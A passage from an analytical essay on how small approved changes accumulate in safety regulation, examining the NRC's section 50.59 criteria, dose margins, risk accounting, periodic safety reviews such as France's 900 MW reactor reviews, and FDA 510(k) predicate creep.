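| 7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material | The operator relaxes the fatigue limit for a coolant pipe |
| 8. depart from an analysis method in the safety report | The operator assumes that pipes absorb more of an earthquake's motion |

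A change that meets a criterion may be safe, but the NRC must confirm that even if the operator is certain. The older rule called such a change an "unreviewed safety question", and some operators concluded that a change they had judged safe could not be one. The NRC removed the term in 1999 to separate whether a change is safe from whether it needs review.

The operator keeps a written evaluation of each change it assessed against the eight criteria. At least every 24 months, it sends the NRC a report that briefly describes these changes and summarizes each evaluation. It must also update the safety report periodically.

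### From "may be increased" to "more than a minimal increase"

Before 1999, an operator needed approval for a change if the probability or consequences of an accident or malfunction "may be increased". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1998), the proposal for the new rule, explains that "may", taken literally, meant operators had to prove that no increase was possible before making a change without approval, even when nobody had a reason to expect an increase.

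The industry interpreted the rule more loosely. Its first guidance document, NSAC-125, appeared in 1989. In 1997 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, submitted a revised version, NEI 96-07. Under this guidance, a change did not count as an increase if its effect was so small or uncertain that there was "no clear trend" towards one. The NRC came to consider this standard reasonable but found that the rule's wording did not permit it. Meanwhile, inspectors and operators disagreed about whether particular changes had needed approval.

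Some plants had also stopped matching their safety reports. The best-known case was Millstone, a three-reactor plant in Connecticut. At the oldest reactor, the operator routinely moved all the fuel into a storage pool during refuelling, although the safety report treated moving about a third of it as normal. An engineer, George Galatis, challenged the practice, and by the spring of 1996 all three reactors were out of service. The NRC calls an unevaluated difference between a plant and its safety report a "de facto" change. Such changes resemble Snook's practical drift more than approved drift, but they also weaken the approval of later changes, because an operator who compares a proposal with an inaccurate report is using the wrong baseline.

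In its proposal, the NRC said that a very strict test would make its staff and the operators spend time on trivial changes, while a lenient one could let safety margins erode without review, "particularly from the cumulative effect of more than one change". It settled on a test of "more than a minimal increase".

Its main argument was that the original licensing decisions had never depended on small differences in probability. Reviewers had sorted accidents into broad classes, such as those likely and those unlikely to happen during a plant's life. They had usually assumed that a piece of equipment would fail and checked whether the plant could cope, without estimating how often the equipment would fail. A minimal increase in probability would therefore not have changed their decision. This is persuasive for one increase, but twenty together might have changed the decision.

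The final standard was looser on probabilities than the old industry guidance, NEI 96-07. Commissioner Edward McGaffigan wrote that "minimal" was meant to allow more than the negligible changes that guidance permitted. The Nuclear Energy Institute had proposed letting operators increase consequences all the way to the established acceptance limit without approval, but the NRC refused because it wanted a chance to check the operator's work well before that point.

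No numerical threshold defines a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident. According to the NRC, an increase can count as more than minimal only if it is discernible and attributable to the change. For an increase to be minimal, the accident must also stay in its original frequency class, but that alone is not enough. Deciding whether an increase in the likelihood of a malfunction is minimal also takes judgement. An operator can usually establish that it is by showing that the equipment still meets its design requirements, such as the earthquake or wind loads it has to withstand.

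These tests are difficult to apply to a series of changes. Suppose fifteen changes each make a pump 5% more likely to fail, and engineers can't estimate the likelihood precisely enough to detect a 5% difference. Each change passes, but together they slightly more than double the likelihood of failure. Some commenters asked for numerical thresholds based on probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often combinations of failures would lead to an accident. The NRC replied that section 50.59 would need more fundamental changes first, and it did not propose using risk models in these reviews until 2026.

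### Ten per cent of the remaining margin

The consequences of an accident are easier to measure, because the safety report gives a calculated radiation dose for each one. The NRC states these doses in rem. For a person at the edge of the site, the limit in the examples is 300 rem to the thyroid, the gland that absorbs radioactive iodine. The Standard Review Plan, the handbook NRC staff use to review plants, gives a lower guideline of 75 rem for an accident while handling fuel. All these figures are for hypothetical accidents, not normal operation.

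An increase is minimal if it is no more than 10% of the gap between the current calculated dose and the limit, and if the new dose does not exceed the guideline. With a current dose *D*, a limit *L* and a guideline *G*, the largest permitted increase is:

$$\min\{0.1 \times (L - D),\; G - D\}$$

In one of the NRC's examples, a change would raise the calculated dose from a fuel-handling accident from 25 to 65 rem. The original dose is 275 rem below the limit, and an increase of up to a tenth of that, 27.5 rem, counts as minimal. This change would add 40 rem, so the operator needs approval even though the new dose would be below the guideline of 75 rem.

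Now suppose the operator reaches 65 rem through two separate changes of 20 rem each. The first raises the dose from 25 to 45 rem and passes because 20 is less than 27.5. The gap is then 255 rem, so the largest minimal increase is 25.5 rem and the second change passes too. The plant ends up with the same calculated dose as in the NRC's example, and the NRC has approved neither change in advance.

The guideline soon stops this series. From 25 rem, the largest first step raises the dose to 52.5 rem. The 10% test alone would then allow an increase to 77.25 rem, but the guideline caps the dose at 75 rem, three times its original value. Any further increase needs approval, apart from a small allowance for uncertainty.

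Some accidents have no guideline of their own, as the NRC notes in discussing the same example, and then only the 10% test and the limit apply. If the operator takes the largest permitted step every time, a tenth of the remaining gap disappears at each step. After *n* steps the dose is:

$$D_n = 300 - 275 \times 0.9^n$$

| Step | Dose before (rem) | Largest minimal increase | Dose after |
|---|---|---|---|
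| 1 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 52.5 |
| 2 | 52.5 | 24.8 | 77.3 |
| 3 | 77.3 | 22.3 | 99.5 |
| 5 | 119.6 | 18.0 | 137.6 |
| 10 | 193.5 | 10.7 | 204.1 |

The figures are rounded. Seven such steps use up just over half of the original gap. Ten steps raise the dose to about 204 rem, roughly eight times the starting dose, but no number of steps can raise it to 300. The allowance is small for a plant that starts close to its limit. In another of the NRC's examples, the calculated dose to staff in the control room is 4 rem and the limit is 5. A change that adds half a rem needs approval, because the largest increase that counts as minimal is 0.1 rem.

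In 1998 the NRC had asked for comment on three definitions. The first allowed a flat 0.5 rem per change, provided that the plant still met the guidelines and limits. The second was a sliding scale, with steps of 10% of the limit while the dose was below half the limit, 5% up to four-fifths of it and 1% beyond that. The third, which most commenters preferred and the NRC adopted, allowed 10% of the remaining gap between the dose and the limit. On the sliding scale, an operator starting at 25 rem with no guideline could have reached the limit of 300 rem in 27 steps. The adopted definition is the only one of the three that prevents repeated steps from using up the whole margin.

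The allowance for uncertainty raises the same problem on a small scale. The NRC treats differences of about 0.1 rem as too small to matter in this kind of calculation, so a plant whose calculated dose is already above its guideline, at 77 rem, can go to 77.1 without approval but would need approval to go to 77.2. The NRC did not explain whether an operator could reach 77.2 in two steps, by treating 77.1 as the current dose after the first change.

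### A safety report that follows the plant

All these comparisons use the safety report "as updated", a moving baseline that the NRC chose deliberately. Once an operator has made a change, the report describes the changed plant, and the operator compares the next change with that description. The operator must even take account of changes it has made since the last formal update.

Operators compare a proposed change with the updated safety analysis report because it describes the plant more accurately than the original. Suppose an operator wants to connect a new pump to a power supply to which it added other equipment five years ago. The original report would show plenty of spare capacity, while the updated one shows how much is left. The updated report can therefore reveal interactions with earlier changes, but it does not show how much the plant has changed since the NRC first licensed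 it.

In one of the NRC's examples, a plant's safety report gives a flow of 700 gallons per minute for the system that supplies water to the steam generators if the normal supply fails. Tests show that the ageing pumps can now deliver only 500. The operator repeats the accident analyses, finds that 500 is enough to keep the plant within its limits, leaves the pumps as they are and changes the figure in the report to 500. It does not need approval to do this. The conclusion may be sound, since the analyses cover the lower flow. But 500 is now the baseline, and an engineer who reads only the current report will not see that the system once had another 200 gallons per minute in reserve.

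A moving baseline can also preserve an improvement. If an operator installs a better filter that lowers a calculated dose from 50 to 25 rem, a later change that would raise it to 55 is an increase of 30 rem and needs approval. Measured from the original 50, the increase would be only 5. Some commenters objected that this could penalise an operator for having made the plant safer. Feng and colleagues found that comparing medical software with its current version similarly favoured keeping improvements.

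### Fixed limits for barriers and control of analysis methods

Criteria 7 and 8 work differently from the other six. In 1999 the NRC used them to replace the requirement for approval of any reduction in the "margin of safety", a phrase that the older rule did not define and that operators and the NRC had interpreted differently for years.

Criterion 7 protects the barriers that keep radioactive material inside the plant. In a power reactor these are generally the metal casing around the fuel, the pipes and vessels that hold the cooling water, and the strong containment structure around them. The safety report contains limits for each barrier, such as a maximum pressure, set far enough below the point of failure to give confidence that the barrier will hold. A change that would exceed one of these limits, even minimally, needs approval, and so does a change to the limit itself, even in the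 safer direction.

Suppose that a containment has a pressure limit of 55 pounds per square inch and a calculated peak of 45 in the worst accident. Ten changes that each add 1 pound can all pass this criterion, because they raise the peak only to 55, but an eleventh can't. The limit stays fixed as changes accumulate, so it caps the total increase at 10 pounds. The operator may use all 10 without prior approval, however, as long as no other criterion applies. The NRC accepts this because it regards the distance between the limit and failure as the margin that matters.

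Fixed limits are of little use if an operator can change the calculation used to check them. Suppose the calculated dose from a fuel-handling accident is 60 rem. The guideline of 75 rem allows an increase of 15 rem. A new method that gives 40 rem for the same plant would allow an increase of 26 rem, although the plant would be no safer. The NRC worried that an operator could revise an analysis, update the report and later rely on the revised analysis to make a change without approval.

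Criterion 8 therefore requires approval for a departure from the methods in the safety report. In one example, the report calculates the stress that an earthquake would put on pipes using a damping value of 0.5%, a measure of how much of the motion the pipes absorb. Raising the value to 2% would lower the calculated stress without any change to the pipes, so the operator needs approval. Criterion 8 does not require approval to enter the measured flow of a new pump, because the flow is a property of the plant, which the other seven criteria cover.

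An operator may still adopt a different calculation method if the NRC has already approved it for the intended use. It may also change part of a method if the new results are more cautious than the old ones or "essentially the same", meaning that any difference is within the calculation's margin of error. This tolerance is much narrower than the one for doses. But because the comparison is again with the report as updated, several revisions could each stay within the margin of error of the one before and together make a calculation noticeably more favourable.

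### Splitting and combining changes

An operator that wanted to avoid a review might divide a 40-rem change into two 20-rem changes. How easily it could do so depends on what counts as one change.

The NRC said it was mainly concerned about the reverse tactic, in which an operator combines a harmful change with a beneficial one so that the total looks minor. In 1998 it said that an operator could treat two changes as one if they were interdependent, meaning that the first caused the second with respect to function or performance, but could not add an unrelated improvement to offset a change that would otherwise need approval. Suppose one change would raise a dose from 50 to 90 rem and a new filter would lower it by 30 rem. Together they add only 10 rem, but the operator has to evaluate them separately. If the operator installs the filter first, the dose falls to 20 rem and the largest increase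 allowed without approval is then 28 rem, so the increase of 40 rem still needs approval.

Several commenters wanted a broader test that would let an operator evaluate changes together if they were interdependent, jointly addressed one design or operational problem, or belonged to a single project to restore, maintain or improve the plant. The NRC agreed with many of these ideas but left the details and examples to later guidance. The NRC bases its instructions to inspectors partly on the Nuclear Energy Institute's revised version of NEI 96-07.

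Operators have less room to split a project into separately evaluated changes when one part can't work without another. In another example from 1999, a new seal for a reactor pump needs 125 gallons of cooling water per minute instead of 100. The extra 25 gallons come from a heat exchanger's supply, which falls from 300 gallons per minute to 275. An operator can't sensibly evaluate the seal while ignoring the heat exchanger's loss, because the seal wouldn't work properly without that water.

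But if an operator replaces two filters with slightly less efficient ones, each replacement works without the other. The commenters' test would have allowed but not required a joint evaluation if both belonged to one project. Section 50.59 of the Code of Federal Regulations has no provision on interdependent changes, and none of its eight criteria requires an operator to add up the effects of separate changes. An operator could evaluate the two replacements separately without trying to evade anything, for example if they were five years apart and different engineers were responsible for each.

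### The report on total effects that the NRC dropped

The NRC saw that its new standard could allow small increases to add up. In the 1998 proposal, under the heading "Cumulative Effect", it wrote that permitting minimal increases would make several existing tasks more important. Operators would have to keep their safety reports complete and accurate, take earlier changes into account when evaluating new ones, and screen proposals carefully. NRC staff would need enough information to judge the cumulative impact.

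The NRC therefore proposed to expand the periodic update of the safety report. Operators would have described how each change affected safety margins and the probability and consequences of accidents and malfunctions. They would also have reported "the net effect of all changes made since the last update", including changes in probabilities, calculated values and equipment performance. Each report would have covered only the period since the previous update, but the NRC could have added up successive reports to find the total effect.

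Sixty organisations and individuals commented on the proposed rule, including 35 utilities with power reactors and six private individuals. Many objected to the new reporting duty, calling it burdensome and unnecessary because the permitted increases were already minimal. They also feared having to do extra evaluations of cumulative effects and put numbers on probabilities they had judged only in words. Others argued that the existing rules already required them to include the results of new analyses, such as a new calculated dose, in the updated report.

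The NRC agreed and removed the proposal from the final rule. It concluded that the additional burden was unwarranted, given the specific criteria it had adopted and the existing duty to update the report.

The first objection does not answer the NRC's concern about the sum of individually minimal increases. The argument about existing updates is stronger, but it applies mainly to doses. If two changes raise a calculated dose from 25 to 45 and then to 65 rem, the updated report will give 65, and a reader can subtract the figure in the original edition to find the total increase. For probabilities, there is often no figure in either edition. The complaint about having to produce numbers was fair on cost, but it also meant that operators often had no figures from which anyone could calculate a total.

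A less expensive version might have covered only the quantities that operators already calculate. Operators could have listed the originally licensed dose for each accident beside the current one, without estimating any new probabilities.

In the 1998 proposal, the NRC's chairman, Shirley Jackson, also suggested a test for the margin of safety that would have applied to a single change or to "the net effect of multiple changes". The operator would have needed approval if the net effect brought the result of an accident analysis closer to its limit than the result the NRC had relied on when licensing the plant. The licensing result would therefore have served as a fixed baseline for later changes. Commenters did not support any standard that required approval for every reduction in accident analysis results, and the NRC chose the barrier limits instead.

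### How well the remaining safeguards cover the total

The rule limits cumulative change best where it sets a fixed number. The dose limits, the guidelines and the barrier limits stay the same when the plant changes, and criterion 8 makes it hard to meet them by switching to a more lenient calculation. An operator can use up much of the margin below these numbers but can't exceed them without the NRC's approval. Engineering codes also set fixed limits, because a change that raises the stress in a pipe above the permitted value never counts as minimal.

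The rule also protects assumptions about people better than the pharmacy in the invented example did. The procedures in the safety report include assumed operator actions and the time needed for them. A proposal that alters either must go through the same process as a change to a pump. Under such a rule, the pharmacy would have had to evaluate any update that halved the pharmacist's time per draft. But someone at the plant must still notice that a change affects an assumption in the report.

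Interactions between changes are harder to control. Criteria 5 and 6 cover new types of accident and malfunctions with new results, and an engineer can use the updated report to consider a proposal together with earlier changes. But the NRC excludes from criterion 5 any accident that would require several independent failures. Operators therefore don't have to study large numbers of improbable combinations, but a series of changes could make such a combination more likely without meeting this criterion.

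The reports submitted every two years help inspectors see what an operator has done, but they describe changes one by one and omit proposals that screened out. The NRC tells its inspectors to understand why it originally approved the licence before they review an operator's evaluation. An inspector who does this can notice that a plant now differs greatly from its original design. Section 50.59 does not require the operator to measure the accumulated change, or to carry out a full assessment however large that change becomes.

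The rules protect least against a gradual rise in the likelihood of accidents and malfunctions. Design requirements rule out some increases, such as those from removing a backup system that the safety report relies on. But an operator can approve smaller increases one after another, often without estimating their size. A reader can see how far a calculated dose has drifted by comparing the first and latest editions of the safety report, but would need a separate model of the plant's risk to see how far the likelihood of a pump failure has drifted.

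## Nuclear checks on the total: risk accounting and ten-yearly reviews

An operator can measure how far a plant's risk has drifted by tracking how much each change adds, or by re-examining the whole plant at set intervals. The NRC relies mainly on the first method, which it applies to changes that need its approval. Many other countries also require the second, usually every ten years.

### Core damage frequency

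Risk accounting starts with a probabilistic risk assessment, or risk model. Analysts begin with an event that disturbs the plant and trace what happens if each safeguard works or fails. In an invented plant, the outside power supply fails 0.02 times a year. Both backup generators then fail in one case in 1,000, and the staff fail to restore cooling in time in one case in ten. The whole sequence has a frequency of:

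$$0.02 \times 0.001 \times 0.1 = 2 \times 10^{-6} \text{ per year}$$

That is once in 500,000 years. The analysts add up the frequencies of all such sequences to get the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that seriously damage the fuel. A second measure, the large early release frequency, counts only accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby can reach safety.

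A risk model can also show how changes interact. Suppose one change doubles the generators' chance of failing, and another doubles the staff's chance of failing to restore cooling. On the original plant, each change alone adds 2 × 10⁻⁶ to the sequence's frequency. Together they make the sequence four times as frequent, which adds 6 × 10⁻⁶. An operator that assesses both changes with the original model will count only 4 × 10⁻⁶ and miss a third of the increase. Updating the model after the first change avoids this error, because the updated model shows that the second change adds 4 × 10⁻⁶.

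### How large an increase the NRC accepts

Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), describes how operators can use such a model to support a request to change their licence. It divides increases in risk into three regions:

| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | Increase in large early release frequency, per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
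|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ ("very small") | Below 10⁻⁷ | Considers it without requiring a calculation of the plant's total risk |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Considers it only if the operator can reasonably show that the total is below 10⁻⁴ for core damage and 10⁻⁵ for large early releases |
| Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ | Does not normally consider it |

A total of 10⁻⁴ means one core damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years. The NRC derived these figures from its safety goals, under which nuclear accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the other risks people face. If a plant's total appears to be considerably above 10⁻⁴, the NRC wants the operator to look for ways to reduce it, even when the proposed increase is very small.

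The figures are approximate. Besides meeting them, the operator must preserve safety margins and defence in depth (several layers of protection that do not all depend on one another) and monitor the affected equipment after the change. The NRC could have allowed larger increases in risk and still met the legal minimum for protecting the public. It chose a stricter policy because risk estimates are uncertain and the industry keeps discovering new safety problems.

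Operators do not have to use the guide, and it does not apply to changes they make under section 50.59 without prior approval. Those changes should still affect the account indirectly, because the risk model has to represent the plant as it is now.

### A dozen very small increases

Suppose a plant has a core damage frequency of 3 × 10⁻⁵. Over several years its operator asks for twelve changes, and the updated model shows that each adds 0.9 × 10⁻⁶. Every increase is in the "very small" region, but the total is:

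$$12 \times 0.9 \times 10^{-6} = 1.08 \times 10^{-5}$$

The core damage frequency has risen by 36%, to 4.08 × 10⁻⁵. If the operator had requested the whole increase at once, the NRC would not normally have considered it, because the increase is above 10⁻⁵.

The 10⁻⁴ guideline stays fixed as changes accumulate, but this plant's operator could make 77 such changes before exceeding it. A plant that started at 9 × 10⁻⁵ could make only 11. As with the radiation doses under section 50.59, the plants with the lowest risk can add the most risk before reaching the limit.

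The NRC expects its staff and operators to track the cumulative effect of changes. The NRC (1997) discussed a draft of its guide in which one of the main principles required both the proposed increases in risk "and their cumulative effect" to be small. The corresponding principle in the 2018 version mentions only the increases.

With each request, an operator should list earlier changes that it has submitted for approval but not yet added to its risk model, with the calculated effect of each. Once a change is in the model, the operator no longer has to list it, and the next increase is measured against a baseline that already includes that change.

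When a result comes close to one of the guidelines, the operator should also describe the cumulative impact of previous changes and the trend in the plant's risk. In the example, 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ is close enough to 10⁻⁶ that a careful reviewer would probably ask for this history. Increases of 0.3 × 10⁻⁶ would attract less attention, but 34 of them would also add up to more than 10⁻⁵.

The guide contains no change budget, meaning a limit on the total increase in risk between full assessments. If the NRC set that limit at 10⁻⁵, the first eleven changes in the example would add up to 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ and the twelfth would trigger an assessment.

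### Bundled changes

An operator may also combine several changes in one request. If any of them increases risk, the operator should calculate the effect of each one separately and compare the total with the acceptance regions. The changes should normally be related, for example by affecting the same system, but the NRC does not rule out unrelated ones. The NRC is stricter under section 50.59, where an operator can't use an unrelated improvement to offset a harmful change.

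Suppose an operator proposes to keep a pump out of service for longer during repairs, which raises risk by 4 × 10⁻⁶, and to install another generator, which lowers it by 3.5 × 10⁻⁶. The net increase of 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ is very small. But the NRC does not want operators to offset a higher risk from fairly likely events with a lower risk from rare ones, such as earthquakes. The combined changes also should not create an important new accident sequence or make a minor one important.

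If the operator later wants to modify part of an approved bundle, it should check whether the whole bundle would still be acceptable. For example, it could not remove the generator five years later without rechecking the rest of the bundle. The NRC sets no similar condition for a series of separate requests.

### What the sum leaves out

Many risk models do not cover every hazard. A complete model would include fires, floods, high winds and earthquakes, as well as periods when the reactor is shut down. The NRC accepts a less complete model if the operator can show that the missing risks would not affect the decision. Suppose a model leaves out fires, and each of a dozen changes moves a few cables into the same room. The operator could plausibly argue each time that the extra fire risk is negligible. After all twelve changes, one fire in that room could disable several safety systems, but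 the model would show no increase in risk.

Other influences are difficult to model. The NRC cites organisational performance, which analysts cannot yet include explicitly. Twelve changes that each give control-room staff a little more to do might therefore add less to the calculated risk than to the real risk. The NRC does ask separately about the burden on staff when a result approaches the guidelines.

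Revisions to the model can also hide drift. Suppose the plant in the earlier example reaches 4.08 × 10⁻⁵, and its analysts then learn from better data that its pumps are more reliable than they had assumed. The calculated total falls to 2.8 × 10⁻⁵. Someone who compares this with the original 3 × 10⁻⁵ will conclude that the plant has become safer, although the twelve changes made it riskier. Adding fires to the model, by contrast, could raise the total without any change to the plant.

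To separate the two effects, the analysts would have to run both the original plant and the current one through the new model. The NRC does not ask for this comparison in the guide's section on cumulative risk.

If the estimates share a wrong assumption, their errors add up instead of partly cancelling as independent errors would. For example, if all twelve estimates use a human error rate that makes them three times too low, the true total increase is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. The NRC asks operators to test whether other reasonable assumptions would change the result. They normally do this for the change under review, so a shared error that matters little in each of the twelve requests could still have a large effect on the total.

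Monitoring can catch some of these mistakes. The NRC is particularly concerned about the combined effect of changes to large groups of equipment, such as testing many valves less often. If the valves then fail more often than the model predicted, the operator has to find the cause and correct it. Monitoring works better for equipment that is run or tested regularly than for safeguards against rare events.

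### The July 2026 proposal

On 1 July 2026, the NRC proposed letting operators use their risk models when they decide for themselves whether a change needs approval. The proposal was part of *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which responds to a May 2025 executive order for a wholesale revision of the agency's regulations. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* counts 17 measures in the full 553-page proposal. A year earlier, the NRC's draft *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation* (2025) offered a risk-based alternative, but only for certain reactors that don't use ordinary water as a coolant.

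Under the new proposal, an operator could choose to use the core damage and large early release frequencies from its risk model to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents or the likelihood of malfunctions. These are the first two criteria of section 50.59, which operators now judge mostly without figures. The model would have to cover the change fully, and the NRC would need to have found the model acceptable in an earlier application. The operator would also have to maintain defence in depth and safety margins.

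In explaining this measure, the NRC argues that a very small calculated increase would not undermine the plant's safety basis. As in 1999, this is a good argument for one change but not for twelve. The explanation does not discuss the cumulative effect of changes that operators approve in this way, and the only heading in the notice that contains the words "cumulative effects" is about the effects of regulation. The explanation also gives no figure for an acceptable increase; the NRC has prepared separate draft guidance on how to apply the measure.

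If the NRC used 10⁻⁶ as the limit, an operator could make all twelve changes in the example without any advance review. But the operator would have a figure for each change, so the complaint about having to produce numbers, which helped defeat the reporting duty in 1999, would no longer apply. The NRC could ask for a running total with little extra work.

A second measure would relax criterion 8, the control on analysis methods. The NRC argues that this criterion discourages operators from replacing decades-old calculations with more accurate ones. Under the change, the NRC would approve an operator's programme for checking a method against data and estimating its uncertainty, and the operator could then adopt new methods that pass those checks.

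More accurate methods are an improvement, but they can also allow further changes to a plant that is no safer than before, which worried the NRC in 1999. The current rule requires the NRC to review many new methods before this happens. Under the proposal, the NRC would have to rely instead on its earlier approval of the checking programme.

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in July that the commissioners might review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In late October, FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reported that the NRC had completed a different rule, on reusing government test data, and had called it the first major change to its reactor regulations since the executive order. So the proposal was evidently not yet final.

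### Periodic safety reviews

In a periodic safety review, the operator carries out a full assessment of its plant on a fixed schedule and the regulator examines the results. The trigger is a date, so the review takes place even if every change since the last one was small. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes international safety standards, describes the method in its guide SSG-25, *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013). It considers ten years a suitable interval and divides the review into 14 safety factors:

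| Area | Safety factors |
|---|---|
| Plant | Design, actual condition of equipment, proof that equipment works in accident conditions, ageing |
| Safety analysis | Analysis of assumed accidents, probabilistic risk assessment, hazards such as floods and fires |
| Experience | The plant's own safety record, lessons from other plants and from research |
| Management | Organisation and safety culture, procedures, human factors, emergency planning |
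| Environment | Radiological impact |

The list includes much that a risk model leaves out, such as the state of the organisation. The reviewers also compare the plant with current standards, not only those in force when it received its licence. An unchanged component can therefore fall short because the standard has become stricter. A review of this kind would have included the 737 MAX's unchanged sensors.

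When a plant falls short of a current standard, the operator looks for reasonable and practicable improvements and has to justify leaving any remaining shortcomings in place. It does not automatically have to rebuild the plant. The operator then makes a global assessment, considering the findings from all 14 factors together, because several shortcomings that seem minor in separate chapters may weaken the same protection.

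One of the IAEA's reasons for repeating the review is that modifications accumulate, and together they may weaken safety or make the plant's safety documents harder to find and use. A review could examine the reserve lost in the NRC's example of ageing pumps alongside any lost elsewhere in the plant, but the reviewers would need records of the earlier baselines.

### France's 900 MW reactors

French law requires a review of each reactor every ten years, after which the nuclear safety authority sets the conditions under which it may keep running. Licences have no fixed expiry date. The fourth review of the country's 32 operating 900-megawatt reactors was especially important because their designers had assumed a working life of 40 years. The reactors share a basic design, so the state-owned operator, EDF, first studied the problems they had in common and then began reviewing each one separately.

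The authority wanted the older reactors' safety to come as close as reasonably possible to that of the newest French design, the EPR at Flamanville. This comparison revealed gaps that the original standards would not have counted as faults. For example, the EPR has an area where a molten core can spread out and cool if it escapes the reactor vessel, and the older reactors had no equivalent.

EDF is therefore adapting the space beneath the older vessels so that molten fuel can spread out there and water can cover it. It is also adding a system that removes heat from the containment without releasing gas outside, and another way to cool the used-fuel pools. Other work improves protection against earthquakes, floods, fires and extreme heat.

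The review is expected to take about 15 years. The authority settled its aims in 2016 and issued its decision on the shared problems in February 2021, and the last individual reviews are due around 2031. Tricastin 1, the first of the reactors to reach this stage, shut down for its ten-yearly inspection and upgrades in 2019, and the authority set the conditions for its continued operation in 2023. EDF is installing the upgrades in two batches several years apart, so each reactor runs for a time with only some of them.

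The cost of the review is hard to isolate. EDF has estimated that its refurbishment programme from 2014 to 2028 would cost about €66 billion, but this covers all its operating reactors and includes the replacement of worn-out equipment and improvements made after the 2011 Fukushima accident. EDF would have had to do some of this work even without a ten-yearly review.

The upgrades add many changes to an old plant, and these changes can interact with one another and with earlier modifications. The safety case for the upgraded plant has to cover those interactions, or the review will create a new baseline that nobody has fully assessed.

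### Why the United States does not require them

The NRC mainly argues that it supervises plants continuously. Its inspectors work at every plant, it studies incidents across the industry, and it can order improvements at any time without waiting for a ten-yearly review. Operators must also monitor how well they maintain important equipment. In the NRC's view, these measures keep each plant's licensing basis, the requirements it must meet, adequate throughout the plant's life.

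Cost is another reason. Under the NRC's backfitting rule, a new requirement for an existing plant must generally bring a substantial safety benefit that justifies its cost. The rule has exceptions, including measures needed for adequate protection. A routine comparison with current standards could produce a long list of differences that matter little for safety, and engineers would have to spend time on all of them.

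Supporters of periodic reviews reply that continuous supervision mostly checks whether a plant meets its existing requirements, and does not regularly test whether those requirements, taken together, are still good enough. Considering improvements one at a time can also miss their combined effect, just as it can with other changes. For example, five upgrades might each bring too little benefit to justify their cost, because each closes only one of several routes to the same accident, while the benefit of making all five might justify the total cost.

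Continuous supervision also depends on enough experienced staff. FedScoop reported that the NRC was losing more people than usual and faced a proposed cut of nearly 200 full-time posts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost some of its most senior and experienced people. But a shortage of experts would also be a problem for periodic reviews, since the regulator has to check the operator's work.

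Reviews on a fixed schedule can still miss the most important problem. Japanese operators were already carrying out ten-yearly reviews before the Fukushima accident, but these did not lead to adequate protection against a large tsunami. The NRC has also compared old plants with newer standards, as it did for a group of early reactors in the Systematic Evaluation Program, which began in 1977, but it has not made this a regular duty.

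Licence renewal is the closest thing the United States has to a scheduled review. An original licence lasts up to 40 years, and each renewal can add up to 20. The NRC's safety review for a renewal focuses on whether the operator can manage the ageing of long-lived equipment. It does not reopen the rest of the licensing basis, so it is much narrower than a full assessment.

The NRC's July 2026 proposal would lengthen renewed licences, and the Atomic Energy Act allows a licence term of up to 40 years. A French reactor would go through about four periodic reviews in 40 years. The proposal would also reduce the updates operators must make to their safety reports after a renewal, which would make it harder to trace a plant's drift by comparing old and new versions of those reports.

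## Medical devices approved by comparison with earlier devices

Most medical devices that need permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reach the market because they resemble a device that is already legal to sell. The manufacturer names the older device, called the predicate, and shows that the new one is "substantially equivalent" to it. The FDA may have cleared the predicate because it resembled a still older device, so a chain of comparisons can run back for decades. Unlike the 737 models, which all came from one company, the devices in such a chain can come from competitors and have quite different uses.

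### The 510(k) route

The route takes its name from section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 1976. US law sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most class I devices need no review. Class III devices, the riskiest, normally need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to show that the device itself is reasonably safe and effective. The 510(k) route is mainly for class II devices, which carry moderate risk. In the 2013 fiscal year, the FDA issued 2,895 510(k) clearances and 44 premarket approvals (Shapiro, 2014, *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*).

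The FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023), a draft guide for manufacturers, describes the test for equivalence. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If it also has the same technological characteristics, it is equivalent. If its materials, design or energy source differ significantly, those changes must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the manufacturer must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The FDA can ask for clinical data but does not always do so.

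If each device in a chain is at least as safe as the one before it, the last is at least as safe as the first. Safety can still decline along the chain because real comparisons are inexact. A laboratory test may be too crude to detect a small loss of safety, and a feature that was safe in one part of the body may not be safe in another. The purpose of the devices can also shift. *Left to Their Own Devices* describes a 2008 test that identifies where in the body a cancer began. Its predicate was software from 2005 that helps diagnose autoimmune disorders, and that software's predicate was a 1995 kit that tests for illicit drugs. All three use a computer program to compare samples. Researchers call this kind of cumulative drift "predicate creep."

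The manufacturer chooses the predicate and can choose a poor one. The Institute of Medicine's *The 510(k) Clearance Process* (2011) notes that a device worse than the state of the art can still enter the market if it matches an eligible older device. A predicate loses its eligibility only if the FDA removes it from the market or a court finds that it does not comply with certain rules. The FDA estimated that 29% of cleared devices had never gone on sale or were no longer available, but manufacturers could still use them as predicates. A hidden fault can also pass from one generation of devices to the next. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* raises this concern about meshes implanted to repair soft tissue, because nobody had adequately assessed most of their predicates.

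### The ancestry of a surgical robot

Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, traced the ancestry of the da Vinci Si, a robot whose arms replace a surgeon's hands in operations through small cuts. They looked up the robot's predicates in the FDA's public records, then the predicates of those predicates, and so on. The resulting network had 2,618 entries but only 50 different devices, because many routes led back to the same ones.

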